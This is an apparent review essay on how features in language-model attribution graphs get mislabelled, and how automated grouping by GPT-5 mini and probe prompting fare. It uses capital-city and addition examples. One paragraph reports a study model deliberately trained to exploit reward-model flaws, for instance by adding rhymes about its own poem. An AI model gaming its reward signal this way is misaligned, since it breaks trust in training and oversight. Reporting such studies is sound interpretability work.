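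Another error is to mistake a detector, which responds to something in the text, for a "say X" feature, or the reverse. The "say 8" label on Neuronpedia may be an error of this kind. A confirmed case is the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which Ameisen and colleagues first labelled "sums ending in 5". The feature does directly promote answers that end in 5, but it belongs to an earlier stage of the calculation than the real "ends in 5" features, which receive input from it, from a 7 + 8 feature and from others like them.

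Confusing the two stages would produce an account of something the model can't do. Suppose a feature gets its input separately from each of the two numbers. Its pre-activation *h* is then a sum of two independent contributions, so

*h*(1, 4) + *h*(2, 3) = *h*(1, 3) + *h*(2, 4)

If the feature fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no feature can compute a general "sum is 5" from the separate numbers in one step. The model needs something like the 6 + 9 feature as an intermediate step, and the wrong label leaves that step out of the account.

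A label can also name the right subject but reverse the feature's effect, as "say Austin" would for the feature in the Dallas graph that makes "Austin" less likely. Lindsey and colleagues often see such features in late layers and suspect, but aren't sure, that they regulate the model's confidence. In a graph for a poem whose second line ends in "rabbit", they found a similar feature that suppresses "rabbit" while promoting the fragments "ra" and "bit". An explainer given only the promoted tokens would very likely label it "say rabbit", so even output evidence can mislead if it leaves out what the feature suppresses.

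### Labels that are true of the corpus but not of the prompt

The remaining fault is harder to see because the label accurately describes the texts on which the feature fires most. But those texts have little to do with the feature's role in this graph.

For example, the label "capital (economics)" fits the corpus but uses the wrong sense of "capital" for the Dallas prompt. The feature survived pruning to 42 features, so it has considerable influence on the output.

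An annotator could reasonably leave this feature out because finance is irrelevant, put it in the "capital" group because it responds to the word, or write that the model briefly considers the financial meaning. The label makes the first and third options more tempting than they should be. The feature's effect on later features is a better guide. If it promotes the "say a capital" features, it belongs with the other "capital" features, even if the texts that activate it most strongly are about something else. If it doesn't, the annotator needs another explanation for its influence.

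Ameisen and colleagues faced a similar choice in the Michael Jordan graph, where their research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. One feature in the graph activates more strongly on "synergy" than on Jordan's name, and they went against the corpus evidence when they labelled it. An explainer working from the strongest activations would probably have labelled the feature "synergy", and an annotator who trusted that label would have dismissed the feature as noise.

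They kept the feature in the Jordan supernode, along with features for the name "Michael" and for other celebrities. Under their rule, a polysemantic feature can join a group if it shares a facet that matters to the prompt. This seems sensible, since a feature that fires on Jordan's name in a prompt about Jordan is a plausible part of how the model recognises him.

The rule has a drawback, though. Suppressing the whole group sharply reduced the model's preference for "basketball", but that doesn't show whether the "synergy" feature contributed.

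The 6 + 9 feature could easily have got a misleading corpus label too. Lindsey and colleagues found that it also fires on academic citations, such as one to volume 36 of *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the last digit again comes from 6 + 9. Citations are common in the texts they used, so "years in citations" would be a fair summary of many of the feature's examples. But on the prompt "36+59=", that label would make the most informative feature in the graph look irrelevant.

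It would also be a mistake to ignore a label drawn from the corpus whenever it doesn't seem to fit the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. In ordinary documents, one feature fired almost exclusively on text about those flaws. In chats, it fired on all 100 short test messages, whatever their subject, but on only one of the same messages without the chat format. An annotator looking at a chat about poetry might have discarded the feature as irrelevant, but its corpus label was the clue that explained the model's behaviour. The model had learned that the flawed reward models favour certain habits, such as adding a rhyme about its own poem. Suppressing the feature and several related ones cut the probability of that rhyme from about 48%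 to 12%.

### How an error gets into the account

Labels first matter when the annotator chooses which features to pin. Birardi and Paulo give the example of feature 74108 in layer 20 of a cross-layer transcoder, which is a "say capital" feature. On the Dallas prompt, its activation peaks at only 3.6, on the word "is", so "is" would be a natural label and the annotator would have good reason to skip the feature. On a related prompt, its activation passes 60 on "the", just before "capital".

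When an annotator skips a feature for this reason, a reader of the shared graph can't tell whether the annotator examined and rejected it or never opened it. Interventions won't reveal the omission either, because nobody tests a feature that isn't in the account. A low replacement score shows that something is missing, but not whether it was left out by mistake, since annotators omit many generic features on purpose. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output their simplified diagrams explain for this reason.

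Patel and colleagues found omissions of this kind in two of 100 questions like the Dallas one, where their software failed to group a feature for the intermediate state or country even though the feature was in the graph. They could find the missing features because they knew which place to look for. Nobody would know what to look for in a graph for an unfamiliar behaviour.

If the annotator does pin a mislabelled feature, it will probably join the group that its label suggests. The group's name then replaces the individual labels in the diagram, so a reader sees "Texas" and not the six features behind it. The edges between groups also depend on who belongs to them. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edge from group *S* to group *T* as

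*E*(*S*→*T*) = Σ *x*(*t*) × *A*′(*S*→*t*) / Σ *x*(*t*), over all members *t* of *T*

where *A*′(*S*→*t*) is the share of *t*'s input that comes from group *S*, and *x*(*t*) is the share that comes from outside *t*'s own group. Edges inside a group don't appear in the diagram at all. If a real step in the computation runs between two features that an annotator has wrongly put together, the step disappears.

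Labels also determine which features people test. To choose groups for their interventions, Patel and colleagues searched the group names for the expected state or country. The search wrongly matched "University" with "University of Budapest" and failed to match "Portuguese" with "Portugal". They removed the false matches by hand and left the missed groups out of the intervention results, which therefore cover only groups whose names contained the expected word.

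The last stage is reuse, since Neuronpedia carries a feature's default label from one graph to the next. Researchers also move features between prompts, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped Texas for California. They had identified the "say Sacramento" features separately. If they had put one of those in the California group by mistake, the model would probably still have answered "Sacramento", but the result would not have shown that the model works out the capital from the state. The swap is therefore a poor check for this error, though it is a good one for features with unrelated meanings, which would be unlikely to produce "Sacramento".

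### A worked example

Suppose that four features act directly on the output "Austin". All the numbers here are invented.

| Feature | Label | What it really does | Direct effect on "Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Texas | responds to Texas | 2.0 |
| B | Texas | says "Austin" | 1.5 |
| C | capital | responds to "capital" | 1.0 |
| D | Dallas | responds to "Dallas" | 0.5 |

The effects add up to 5.0. An annotator who trusts the labels puts A and B in a "Texas" group, which then accounts for 3.5 / 5.0 = 70% of the direct effect. Correcting B's label, without changing any edge, lowers the Texas share to 2.0 / 5.0 = 40% and moves the other 30% to "say Austin".

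The difference also affects the steps in the account. Suppose A gets all its input from D, while B gets half from A and half from C. With correct labels, the diagram shows the two-step route that makes the Dallas prompt interesting. Dallas promotes Texas, and then Texas and "capital" contribute equally to "say Austin".

With A and B in one group, the edge from A to B is internal and vanishes. For A, the outside share *x* is 1, and for B it is 0.5, so the edge from "capital" to the "Texas" group is

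(1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

The step that combines the state with the word "capital" now appears as a weak arrow from "capital" to "Texas". The annotator might drop the arrow or conclude that the word "capital" helps the model identify the state.

The mixed group would also pass the checks annotators usually apply. A promotes B, and both promote "Austin", as expected of features in one group. The missing step therefore looks like evidence that the group is coherent.

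An intervention also appears to support the wrong account. Suppressing A and B to zero reduces the total from 5.0 to 1.5, the 70% fall that account predicts. If another answer has a score of 2.0, it now overtakes "Austin". Suppressing only the real Texas feature would remove its own contribution of 2.0 and another 0.75 because B would lose half its input. The total would be 2.25, and "Austin" would stay ahead. In this example, suppressing the mislabelled group gives a more impressive result than suppressing the correct one.

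Suppressing "capital" would be a better test if the annotator predicts the size of the effect. If they have dropped the weak arrow, their diagram implies a fall of 1.0, or 20%. The actual fall is 1.75, or 35%, because B loses half its input again. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their own validation is "very coarse" and typically checks only the direction of an effect. Such a check would miss the error here, because "Austin" falls in both the prediction and the actual result. Opening feature B and finding "Austin" at the top of its promoted tokens would be quicker than either experiment.

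### The chance of at least one error

If each of the 21 features in the public Dallas annotation has an independent probability *e* of being labelled wrongly, the chance of at least one wrong label is

1 − (1 − *e*)²¹

With an error rate of 5%, the chance of at least one wrong label is about 66%. At 20%, it is about 99%, and the expected number of wrong labels is just over four. Both rates are assumptions, but even a fairly good labelling method would mislabel at least one feature in most annotations of this size.

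The errors are probably correlated. One explainer usually labels all the features in a layer from the same corpus, with the same instructions and kinds of evidence. If it isn't given the promoted tokens, it is likely to miss the output roles of many features. The features within a group also resemble each other. All six in the public "Texas" group fire on "Dallas", so a mistake the explainer makes about one may well recur in the rest. An annotator who has just accepted five "Texas" labels will also probably not check the sixth carefully.

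Correlation between label errors makes an error-free graph more likely, but makes the errors that do occur more serious. In the extreme case, the labels in each of the five groups are either all right or all wrong. At a 20% error rate, the chance of any error then falls from 99% to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, but each error affects an entire group. For the six Texas features, the chance that at least four labels are wrong is about 1.7% if the errors are independent and 20% if they always occur together. The true chance is presumably somewhere in between, and nobody seems to have measured it.

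### Why many errors do little harm

People who work with these graphs can fairly reply that an account doesn't need every label to be right, because groups contain a lot of redundancy. Ameisen and colleagues treat individual features as partial contributors to a component of the mechanism. If five of six "Texas" features are about Texas, one wrong label won't make the group's name wrong.

But this protection varies between groups. In the graph for the made-up acronym "NDAG", the group for saying a word that starts with D has six features, while the one for adding an A has only one. A wrong label on that feature makes the whole group wrong. Redundancy also helps much less if the errors are correlated, because when one label in the D group is wrong, the other five may be wrong in the same way.

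Another advantage of the graphs is that their edges don't depend on labels. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. So the graph is a fairly good guide to which features affect which, whatever their labels, and an annotator who finds a wrong label can correct it without tracing the graph again.

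There is also direct evidence that human-labelled groups pick out features that matter. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the other 49 states and tried to redirect the answer to "Austin" by amplifying groups from the public Dallas annotation while suppressing the original state's features. This worked for 38 of the 49 states, whereas random sets with the same number of features in each layer never worked. They counted a success if any of several combinations of groups produced "Austin", which makes the test easier to pass, but the random sets had the same advantage. The result would be very surprising if the labels were mostly wrong. It is less informative about whether a "say Austin" feature was wrongly placed in the Texas group, because amplifying that feature would only have helped produce "Austin".

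Many errors also leave the main claim intact. If an annotator labels the feature for Texas law and government simply "Texas", the account of the Dallas prompt loses nothing important. In the worked example, Texas is still the largest direct contributor at 40%, and the model still represents the state on the way to its capital. But the claim that Texas contributes more than everything else combined is false, and so is any claim that the model goes straight from the state to the answer. One bad label may be enough to falsify a claim about how much Texas contributes or in what order the steps occur, whereas the claim that Texas is involved can remain true despite quite a few bad labels.

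## Can a language model group features from their labels alone?

Patel and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a short description of each feature in an attribution graph and asked it to sort the features into groups, called supernodes. This method uses only the meaning of the descriptions, whereas Anthropic's earlier attempts at clustering used numerical data such as the features' decoder vectors. On simple factual prompts, GPT-5 mini's supernodes scored about as well as those made by people. They also scored well on addition prompts, even though they showed almost nothing about how the model being studied adds.

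### From descriptions to supernodes

GPT-5 mini first describes every feature with a name of one to five words, followed by a fragment or two of detail. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph is named "say capital city" and described as firing on words such as "in" and "the" before locations and promoting names such as Washington, Beijing and Canberra.

Patel and colleagues instruct GPT-5 mini to treat the activating texts as the main evidence, to rely on the output tokens only when they form a clear pattern, and to use the prompt only to resolve ambiguities. They also tell it to name a feature "say X" only if the highlighted tokens are structural words that lead up to some particular content. If the tokens are content words, it should name the feature after the concept itself. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but some features respond to one concept and promote another, like the one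 that fires on business competition and promotes the concept of war. That feature's name would probably mention only business, though the detail after the name could still include war.

GPT-5 mini then groups the features in three phases:

1. To discover the groups, it sorts the 50 features with the most influence on the output and names each group.
2. It assigns the remaining features, 50 at a time, to the existing groups or leaves them ungrouped. It can create a new group at this stage, but only rarely.
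3. It refines the result by dissolving groups about grammar, merging groups for irrelevant senses of a word, renaming unclear groups, moving misplaced features and dropping irrelevant groups.

The first phase largely determines which groups exist, but it covers only the top 50 features, fewer than one in ten in a graph with 585. A wrong label among those 50 can therefore create a group that later gains other features with similar labels.

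During grouping, GPT-5 mini gets one line of text per feature, containing an ID and a description, but no example texts or edges. If two features are both described as "Texas" but feed different parts of the graph, nothing in its input shows that they might belong in different groups. In *Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, language-model agents instead follow the edges from node to node to answer a question about the model being studied, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features.

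### What the instructions favour

The stated goal of the grouping prompts is a "cohesive attribution graph" that brings out the main meaning of the target model's prompt. In every phase, GPT-5 mini also receives that prompt and the target model's most likely outputs, so it has the intended start and end of the account before it sorts any features.

Several rules filter out features and groups that seem irrelevant. Grammar features stay ungrouped unless the prompt is about grammar. A valid group should feel connected to at least one other group and not be "an isolated curiosity". In the refinement phase, GPT-5 mini drops groups that have no clear connection to the reasoning or the predicted output.

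Each of these rules is reasonable by itself. For example, a feature for the word "is" seldom helps explain why a model answered "Austin", and people leave such features out too. But together the rules favour the explanation a reader would have expected before seeing the graph. If the model reached its answer by an unusual route, the relevant group might look unrelated and GPT-5 mini could drop it, whereas a human annotator could check the edges before dropping it.

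The rule on word senses has a similar effect. When a group reflects a sense of a word that the prompt doesn't use, GPT-5 mini should give it a neutral name ending in "(general)" that doesn't mention the other subject. The "capital (economics)" feature in the Dallas graph would presumably end up under "capital (general)", if it were grouped at all. A reader would be less likely to think the model had considered finance, but would also lose the clue that the feature fires mainly on text about finance.

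Patel and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini some rules that discourage oversimplified accounts. The most important is that group names "must come from member descriptions, not from the prompt and output context". GPT-5 mini must also separate features that suppress a concept from features that represent it, and it should usually keep groups for competing answers and neighbouring places. These rules seem to have had some effect. The French prompt about Michael Jordan's sport produced a "say football" group that competes with the right answer. The prompt about the capital of the state containing Wilmington produced groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey, which an account tracing only the path from Wilmington through Delaware to Dover would have left out.

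The naming rule makes it harder for GPT-5 mini to invent a step while grouping. It doesn't protect against errors in the descriptions, which GPT-5 mini also wrote with the prompt in view. If a description is wrong, the rule requires the group's name to repeat the mistake.

Some examples in the instructions closely fit questions about capitals. They include "say California", neighbouring states and a "containment verb", which would describe "containing" in the Dallas prompt. Patel and colleagues probably adjusted the instructions while looking at prompts like these, so the method may work less well on other subjects.

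### Scores on the reference graphs

Patel and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini's groups with human ones on the 15 reference graphs from Hanna and colleagues' library. They used two tests similar to their tests of single labels. In feature detection, a judge sees a group's name and must pick the one feature description out of ten that belongs to the group. In text detection, the judge must pick the five texts out of ten that come from the group's features. GPT-5 mini was the main judge.

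| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph | Groups per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – | – |

The top-50 version is the fairest comparison with the human groups because it covers a similar number of features. It scores much better than they do on feature detection but no better on text detection. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, the human groups score 0.63 on feature detection and 0.64 on text detection, the top-50 version 0.79 and 0.63, and the full version 0.93 and 0.66. Nearly all of GPT-5 mini's advantage is on feature detection, which uses descriptions that GPT-5 mini wrote itself.

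We would expect this even if the human groups were just as good. GPT-5 mini sorted the features by their descriptions and took the group names from the same descriptions, so the two should match. The human annotators named their groups without seeing these descriptions. They may also have grouped features because they feed the same later nodes, which is a good reason to group them but doesn't appear in any description.

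Feature detection also can't reveal an error shared by every description in a group. Suppose GPT-5 mini describes six "say Austin" features as "Texas" and puts them in a group named "Texas". The judge receives that name along with one of the six descriptions and nine unrelated ones. It picks "Texas" every time, so the group gets a perfect score although all six descriptions are wrong. Text detection is a better check because it uses real texts. But "say Austin" features probably fire in a lot of text about Texas, so text detection could miss this error too.

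Patel and colleagues repeated the tests with two other judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. On feature detection, GPT-5 mini's full version again scored far higher than the human groups, 93.3% to 65.7% with Gemini and 84.9% to 58.3% with Claude. So the result isn't just due to GPT-5 mini favoring its own work as judge. But the new judges read the same descriptions, so they would be just as likely to miss an error in them. On text detection, both rated the human groups higher by about one percentage point or less.

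The full version's score of 93.4% doesn't show that grouping more features gives a better annotation. Its groups have about 26 features each, compared with five in the human graphs. In the second phase, GPT-5 mini adds features whose descriptions match an existing group. The judge's task is almost the same, so a high score is not surprising. But this can't fully explain the score, because feature detection stays between 80% and 84% as the number of features considered rises from 50 to 200, and only goes above 90% when GPT-5 mini groups all of them.

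The refinement phase makes little difference to the scores. Patel and colleagues describe its effect on feature detection as a small, consistent improvement, but the score fell in two of the five settings they tested. The text detection score rose in four settings and stayed the same in the fifth. In the full version, refinement removed an average of 43 features and about three groups from each graph, so its main benefit is probably that it makes the graph easier to read.

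Patel and colleagues conclude that their groups are as interpretable as human ones. The text detection scores support this only in that GPT-5 mini's names are as useful as names written by people for identifying the texts that activate a group. Neither test measures whether the groups explain the output equally well.

### Finding the intermediate state or country

A more demanding test is whether the groups include a step that researchers already expect. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about other countries. For "The capital of the country containing Munich is", for instance, there should be a group for Germany. GPT-5 mini produced the expected group for 97 of the prompts. In two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable feature that GPT-5 mini did not group.

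The count of 97 is based on the names of the groups, so a single feature labelled "Germany" could be enough. Patel and colleagues therefore intervened on the groups to check that they affect the output. This is important evidence that GPT-5 mini wasn't just giving plausible names to irrelevant features. But, as with the swap of Texas for California, the intervention could succeed even if the "Germany" group also contained "say Berlin" features.

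The prompt may also influence the names. GPT-5 mini is given the prompt both when it describes the features and when it groups them, and it can identify Munich as a German city. If a feature fires on several European countries, GPT-5 mini might name it "Germany" because the prompt requires that country. It is instructed not to use the prompt this way, but it might not comply.

A simple control would be to give GPT-5 mini the features of the Munich graph with a prompt about Toronto. Whether it found a group for Germany or Canada would show if the name came from the features or the prompt. A high recovery rate with mismatched prompts would make the 97 much more convincing.

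Patel and colleagues also tried the method on the same 100 prompts with raw neurons instead of transcoder features, using the same instructions and collecting activating texts from the same corpus. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so they had GPT-5 mini describe each direction separately and used the description that matched the sign of the neuron's activation on the prompt.

| Unit | Grouped per graph | Ungrouped per graph | Share grouped |
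|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 32.1 | 116.0 | 21.6% |
| Transcoder features | 26.8 | 17.8 | 60.2% |

They take this as a sign that many neurons don't represent a clean concept. Some of the neuron graphs also lacked useful groups. For the prompt about Burlington, GPT-5 mini found Vermont among the transcoder features but not among the neurons. For Wilmington, it didn't find the Philadelphia and New Jersey groups.

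The difference between 21.6% and 60.2% probably exaggerates the gap, because the neuron graphs were more than three times as large. Patel and colleagues kept 150 neurons per graph so that the number grouped would be similar for both kinds of graph. But the extra neurons have less influence on the output and may more often be irrelevant. Comparing the 45 most influential units of each kind would be fairer. A unit with a clear meaning can also be left ungrouped because it has nothing to do with the prompt.

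Even on these simple questions, GPT-5 mini left about 40% of the transcoder features out of its groups. These features had enough influence on the output to survive pruning, so a diagram that shows only the groups omits quite a lot.

### Good scores without a mechanism

The method failed in the study's most informative experiment, which Patel and colleagues ran on about 200 additions of two- and three-digit numbers. Addition is a good test because researchers have a fairly detailed account of how a language model does it. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers along two parallel paths, one estimating the size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first path gives a number near 92 and the second a number ending in 5, and together they give 95.

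GPT-5 mini's groups contained hardly any trace of such a process. The addition graphs had 1,885 groups in total, and a language model sorted their names by type:

| What the name describes | Number of groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on the surface of the prompt, such as "plus sign" | 1,228 | 65% |
| Saying a number | 542 | 29% |
| An arithmetic mechanism | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

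Many of these groups would also belong in a correct account of addition, which has to start with the digits and end with an answer. But few groups describe the mechanism in between. GPT-5 mini produced only 12 such groups across about 200 graphs, so around 94% of the graphs, or more, had none.

Yet the groups passed the usual tests. On 20 of the addition graphs, feature detection averaged 87%, compared with 66.6% for human groups on the reference graphs. The prompts differ, so this doesn't mean the addition groups are better, but it does show that groups can score high while leaving out the entire mechanism. Text detection was lower, at 70%, which was some sign of a problem, but still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

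Patel and colleagues also conclude that the scores seem to measure whether a group is internally coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. For example, a group called "plus sign" is perfectly coherent if all its features fire on plus signs. The favourable scores on the 15 reference graphs are therefore limited evidence that those groups are meaningful. Their resemblance to the human groups is better evidence. For the groups on the capitals prompts, the interventions are the best evidence.

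The study's comparison with random groups shows only that GPT-5 mini's groups are better than arbitrary ones. A stricter baseline would help, such as the one Heap and colleagues recommend, which compares the trained model with a copy that has random weights. A "plus sign" group would probably score well in that copy too, even though the copy can't add. A group that scored well only in the trained model would be more interesting.

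It isn't clear which step of the method caused the failure, but the descriptions are a likely source. The 6 + 9 feature that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku fires on academic citations, but also on a table of astronomical observations in which a period starts at minute 6 and should last 38 or 39 minutes, and so end at minute 45. It also fires on a business table in which the cost rises by $8,970 each month. An explainer given only a few such texts would be more likely to write "numbers in tables" than to work out the sum in each one.

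GPT-5 mini's groups for the addition prompts include "year digits" and "digits and currency". Patel and colleagues call such names vague, but one might also expect them if the addition features had been labeled from citations and price tables. If so, better grouping instructions wouldn't be enough, because the labels would already lack the information GPT-5 mini needed.

Another possibility is that Gemma-2-2B, the model in this experiment, adds differently from Claude. It writes numbers one digit at a time, so the output in the two addition graphs that Patel and colleagues show is only the first digit of the answer (5 for 114 + 405 = 519, and 1 for 60 + 90 = 150). The model usually doesn't need the last digits to get the first one right, so the last-digit path might be weak or absent in these graphs. But it would still need to estimate the size of the sum, and the groups don't show that either.

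The transcoders may also have hidden part of the mechanism. In their multi-laboratory review, Lindsey and colleagues mention evidence that models represent numbers on a helix-like shape and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs of the same task show separate features for particular combinations of inputs. Even a perfect annotation of one graph might therefore miss the general method. This only partly explains the shortcomings of GPT-5 mini's groups, because their labels rarely mention the features for particular combinations, which the graphs do show.

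Patel and colleagues suspect that describing features and then grouping the descriptions could still work for arithmetic with refinements to both steps. They suggest using the known structure of addition as a target for future methods. This would be a much better test than the current scores, because an annotation could pass only by finding real structure. But researchers might tune their instructions until a language model produced the names they were looking for, so they would need to reserve another well-understood task to check whether the improvement carried over.

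### Searching for surprising graphs

Automation is most useful if it can find interesting graphs that nobody would otherwise have time to read. Patel and colleagues tried this with 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, though their workshop abstract gives the number as 200. They kept only cases where Gemma-2-2B's top prediction was the true next word, with a probability of at most 80%. They also excluded answers such as "the" and "of". One prompt was "Some of the best candidates for future deep", where the next word is "space".

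After GPT-5 mini annotated the graphs, a language model scored each one from 1 to 10 on five qualities: a hidden intermediate step, competing answers, abstraction, an unexpected mechanism, and any other interesting structure. The researchers then reviewed ten graphs by hand and found two of them interesting.

Annotating all 1,000 graphs by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, so finding two interesting ones by reviewing ten would be quite a good result if such graphs are rare. But ten is a very small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. It is also hard to tell how much the scoring helped without knowing how many interesting graphs the researchers would have found in a random sample.

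Wrong labels are a particular problem in a search for surprising graphs because they can make an ordinary graph look surprising. The model that scores the graphs is given the group names and some feature descriptions, but not the texts behind them. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 1,000 graphs contain an unexpected mechanism and another 50 appear to only because of labelling errors. If the model picks out all 70, only 29% of its finds are real. The search will favour labelling errors whenever they look more surprising than the real mechanisms. The grouping instructions may also have removed some real surprises that seemed irrelevant.

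One of the two interesting graphs involves the name "North Fork" and may show the model planning ahead, though there is reason for caution. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) examined Gemma-2-2B on programming tasks and found that it planned on some and improvised on others, with no clear rule for which. The model also improvised on a poem for which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned. Under the study's definition, a model plans if it represents a later token in advance and if that representation influences the tokens leading up to the later one. A feature label can suggest that the first condition holds, but checking the second requires an intervention.

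## Does testing features on related prompts give more reliable labels?

Testing features on related prompts probably gives more reliable labels for groups of features, but there is little evidence that it does for individual features. The best-tested method is probe prompting, which measures how the features in an attribution graph respond to a few short texts related to the prompt. Groups built this way steered a model to a chosen answer far more often than features picked at random or by their influence. However, the labels come from the words in the probes, so the same feature can have different labels in different graphs.

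The method dates from November 2025, when only graph metrics and comparisons between prompts supported it. In June 2026, Birardi and Paulo revised *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* to add about 45,000 interventions on Gemma-2-2B.

### From probes to names

A language model first lists the concepts in the prompt, such as Texas, Dallas and "capital", and writes a short text, or probe, for each. Birardi's post about the first version, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, gives the five probes for the Dallas graph. One is "entity: A city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and the others are about Texas, Austin, and the words "capital" and "containing". A person can check the list of concepts, and software carries out the other steps.

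The software runs the model on every probe and records each feature's activation on each token. It condenses these measurements into an activation signature, which includes the token where the feature peaks in each probe and whether that token is a content word, such as "Texas", or a function word, such as "is". Two other parts of the signature are

peak consistency = probes with the most common peak token / all probes

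sparsity = tokens on which the feature is inactive / all tokens

For instance, a feature that peaks on "Texas" in four of five probes has a peak consistency of 0.8. If it fires on six of the ten tokens in a probe, its sparsity there is 0.4.

Fixed rules then give each feature one of four roles and a name:

| Role | Main thresholds | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | peaks on a single token, with a consistency of at least 0.80 | that token, such as "Dallas" |
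| Concept | peaks on content words, with a confidence of at least 0.50 | the content word with the highest activation |
| Relationship | median sparsity below 0.45, so it fires on much of the text | "(Texas) related", after the content word with the highest total activation |
| Say X | peaks on function words in at least half the probes, with a confidence of at least 0.90, in layer 7 or later | "Say (Austin)", after a nearby content word |

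Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Birardi chose the thresholds by hand, but the roles don't depend much on their exact values. When Birardi and Paulo moved each of the four main thresholds by 10%, at most 1.5% of about 8,000 features changed role. The four roles are a simplification, though. Three clustering methods applied to the same signatures produced 8, 10 and 13 groups.

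Unlike a label on Neuronpedia, a name from probe prompting is based on texts close to the prompt under study, so it can describe a role that the feature rarely plays in the corpus. The name also depends heavily on which concepts the language model proposed for testing. If the target model reached "Austin" through a concept that was not proposed, no probe would test for it.

### Feature 20:74108

The clearest case for testing features on related prompts is feature 20:74108, the "say capital" feature, which peaks weakly on "is" in the Dallas prompt. From that prompt alone, we can't tell whether the feature responds to the word "is" or to what the model is about to write.

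Across the probes, the feature peaks on both "is" and "the". Its highest activation, 63.31, is on a token just before "capital" and is more than 17 times its peak on the Dallas prompt. A simple "is" detector wouldn't behave like this. Because the feature is in a late layer and consistently peaks on function words, it counts as a "say X" feature under the rules.

To find X, the software uses a list that gives a search direction for each function word. It searches forward from "is" and "the", and in both directions from a comma. It takes the nearest content word within seven tokens, which here is "capital", and names the feature "Say (capital)".

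This is better evidence than a single peak on "is", but it still only shows where the feature fires. The rule doesn't use the tokens that the feature promotes, so it could give a "say" name to a feature that suppresses the next word. The name is also ambiguous, because the feature might promote the word "capital" or the names of capital cities. Checking its promoted tokens could help settle both questions.

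The rules have some simpler faults too. The first version named a feature for "New York" after its first token, "New". It also looked forward from "of" even though it was specified to look back, so in "capital of Texas" it would pick "Texas" instead of "capital".

### When the same feature gets two names

Texas is the only state named in the five Dallas probes, so a feature that responds to any US state would peak on "Texas" and get the name "Texas". Probes about Oklahoma or California would expose the mistake, but the method takes its concepts from the prompt, so it would not normally include those states.

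Comparing the Dallas and Oakland graphs suggests that this happens in practice. The two graphs share 148 features, of which 119 are in the same supernode in both. The other 29 changed supernodes, including fifteen that moved from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)" and four that moved from "Texas" to "California". Birardi and Paulo consider these changes appropriate because each feature plays the corresponding role on each prompt.

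That is reasonable if the name only has to describe one graph. But a feature that gets both names probably isn't specific to Austin or Sacramento. It might be a general "say a capital" feature, or it might fire on the word "is" regardless of what comes next. In either case, it would be wrong to describe the feature as the step where the model selects "Austin".

Some changes have no such explanation. Birardi and Paulo compared graphs within four domains and counted how often a shared feature appeared in supernodes with unrelated meanings. The rate was 7.3% for US states, 18.4% for products, 19.1% for paintings and 39.7% for books. They suspect the high rate for books is partly due to software that handles literary names such as "Anna Karenina" badly. Even so, these are errors or ambiguities in the supernode names, and someone reading a single graph would see no sign of them.

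The names of relationship features look particularly fragile. Feature 12928 in layer 1 has the automated label "AssemblyCulture", which gives an annotator no useful information about Dallas. Probe prompting names it "(Texas) related", but in the probes the feature peaks on formatting words such as "entity" and "attribute". The name comes from its total activation on content words, which is 101 for "Texas", 91 for "Dallas" and 91 for "state". The lead for "Texas" is small enough that a slightly different set of probes could have produced "(state) related".

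Birardi's post supports the new name with a Texas government document, which is among the texts that activate the feature most strongly. One document is weak evidence, especially since the search for it began with Texas in mind. The post also reports that the names of the five most influential supernodes all match their strongest activations. They match almost by definition, because the software takes the names from those activations.

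There is better evidence that the signatures are stable. When Birardi and Paulo reworded the prompts, the features peaked on the same token 85–98% of the time, depending on the domain. A feature's behaviour can therefore be quite consistent even when its label is too specific.

### Swapping one state for another

Probe prompting sorted 458 of the Dallas graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The resulting annotation has a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the public human annotation, but it includes about twenty times as many features.

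The entity swap is a better test of the names, because neither score depends on them. It starts with a prompt about another state, such as the one about Oakland, which the model would normally complete with "Sacramento". The researchers multiply the features in that state's groups by −2 to suppress them, and amplify features from the Dallas groups, by default to 20 times their stored activation. If the amplified features represent Texas and Austin, the model should answer "Austin".

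Producing a particular new answer is harder than removing the original one, because it requires features that carry information about the new answer. Disrupting the model is enough to remove the original. Across the US states, suppressing and amplifying the labelled groups removed the original answer in 92.8% of swaps, but random sets of features did so in 83.4%. In the other three domains, the random sets removed it more often than the labelled groups did.

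This weakens a common kind of evidence for labels. Before the revision, Birardi wrote that it would count against the labels if suppressing the "Say Austin" features had no effect on the probability of "Austin". The labels could easily pass that test even if they were wrong, since many features with other meanings might also lower the probability when suppressed.

### Results for 49 source states

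Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect prompts about each of the other 49 states to "Austin", using several ways of choosing which Dallas features to amplify.

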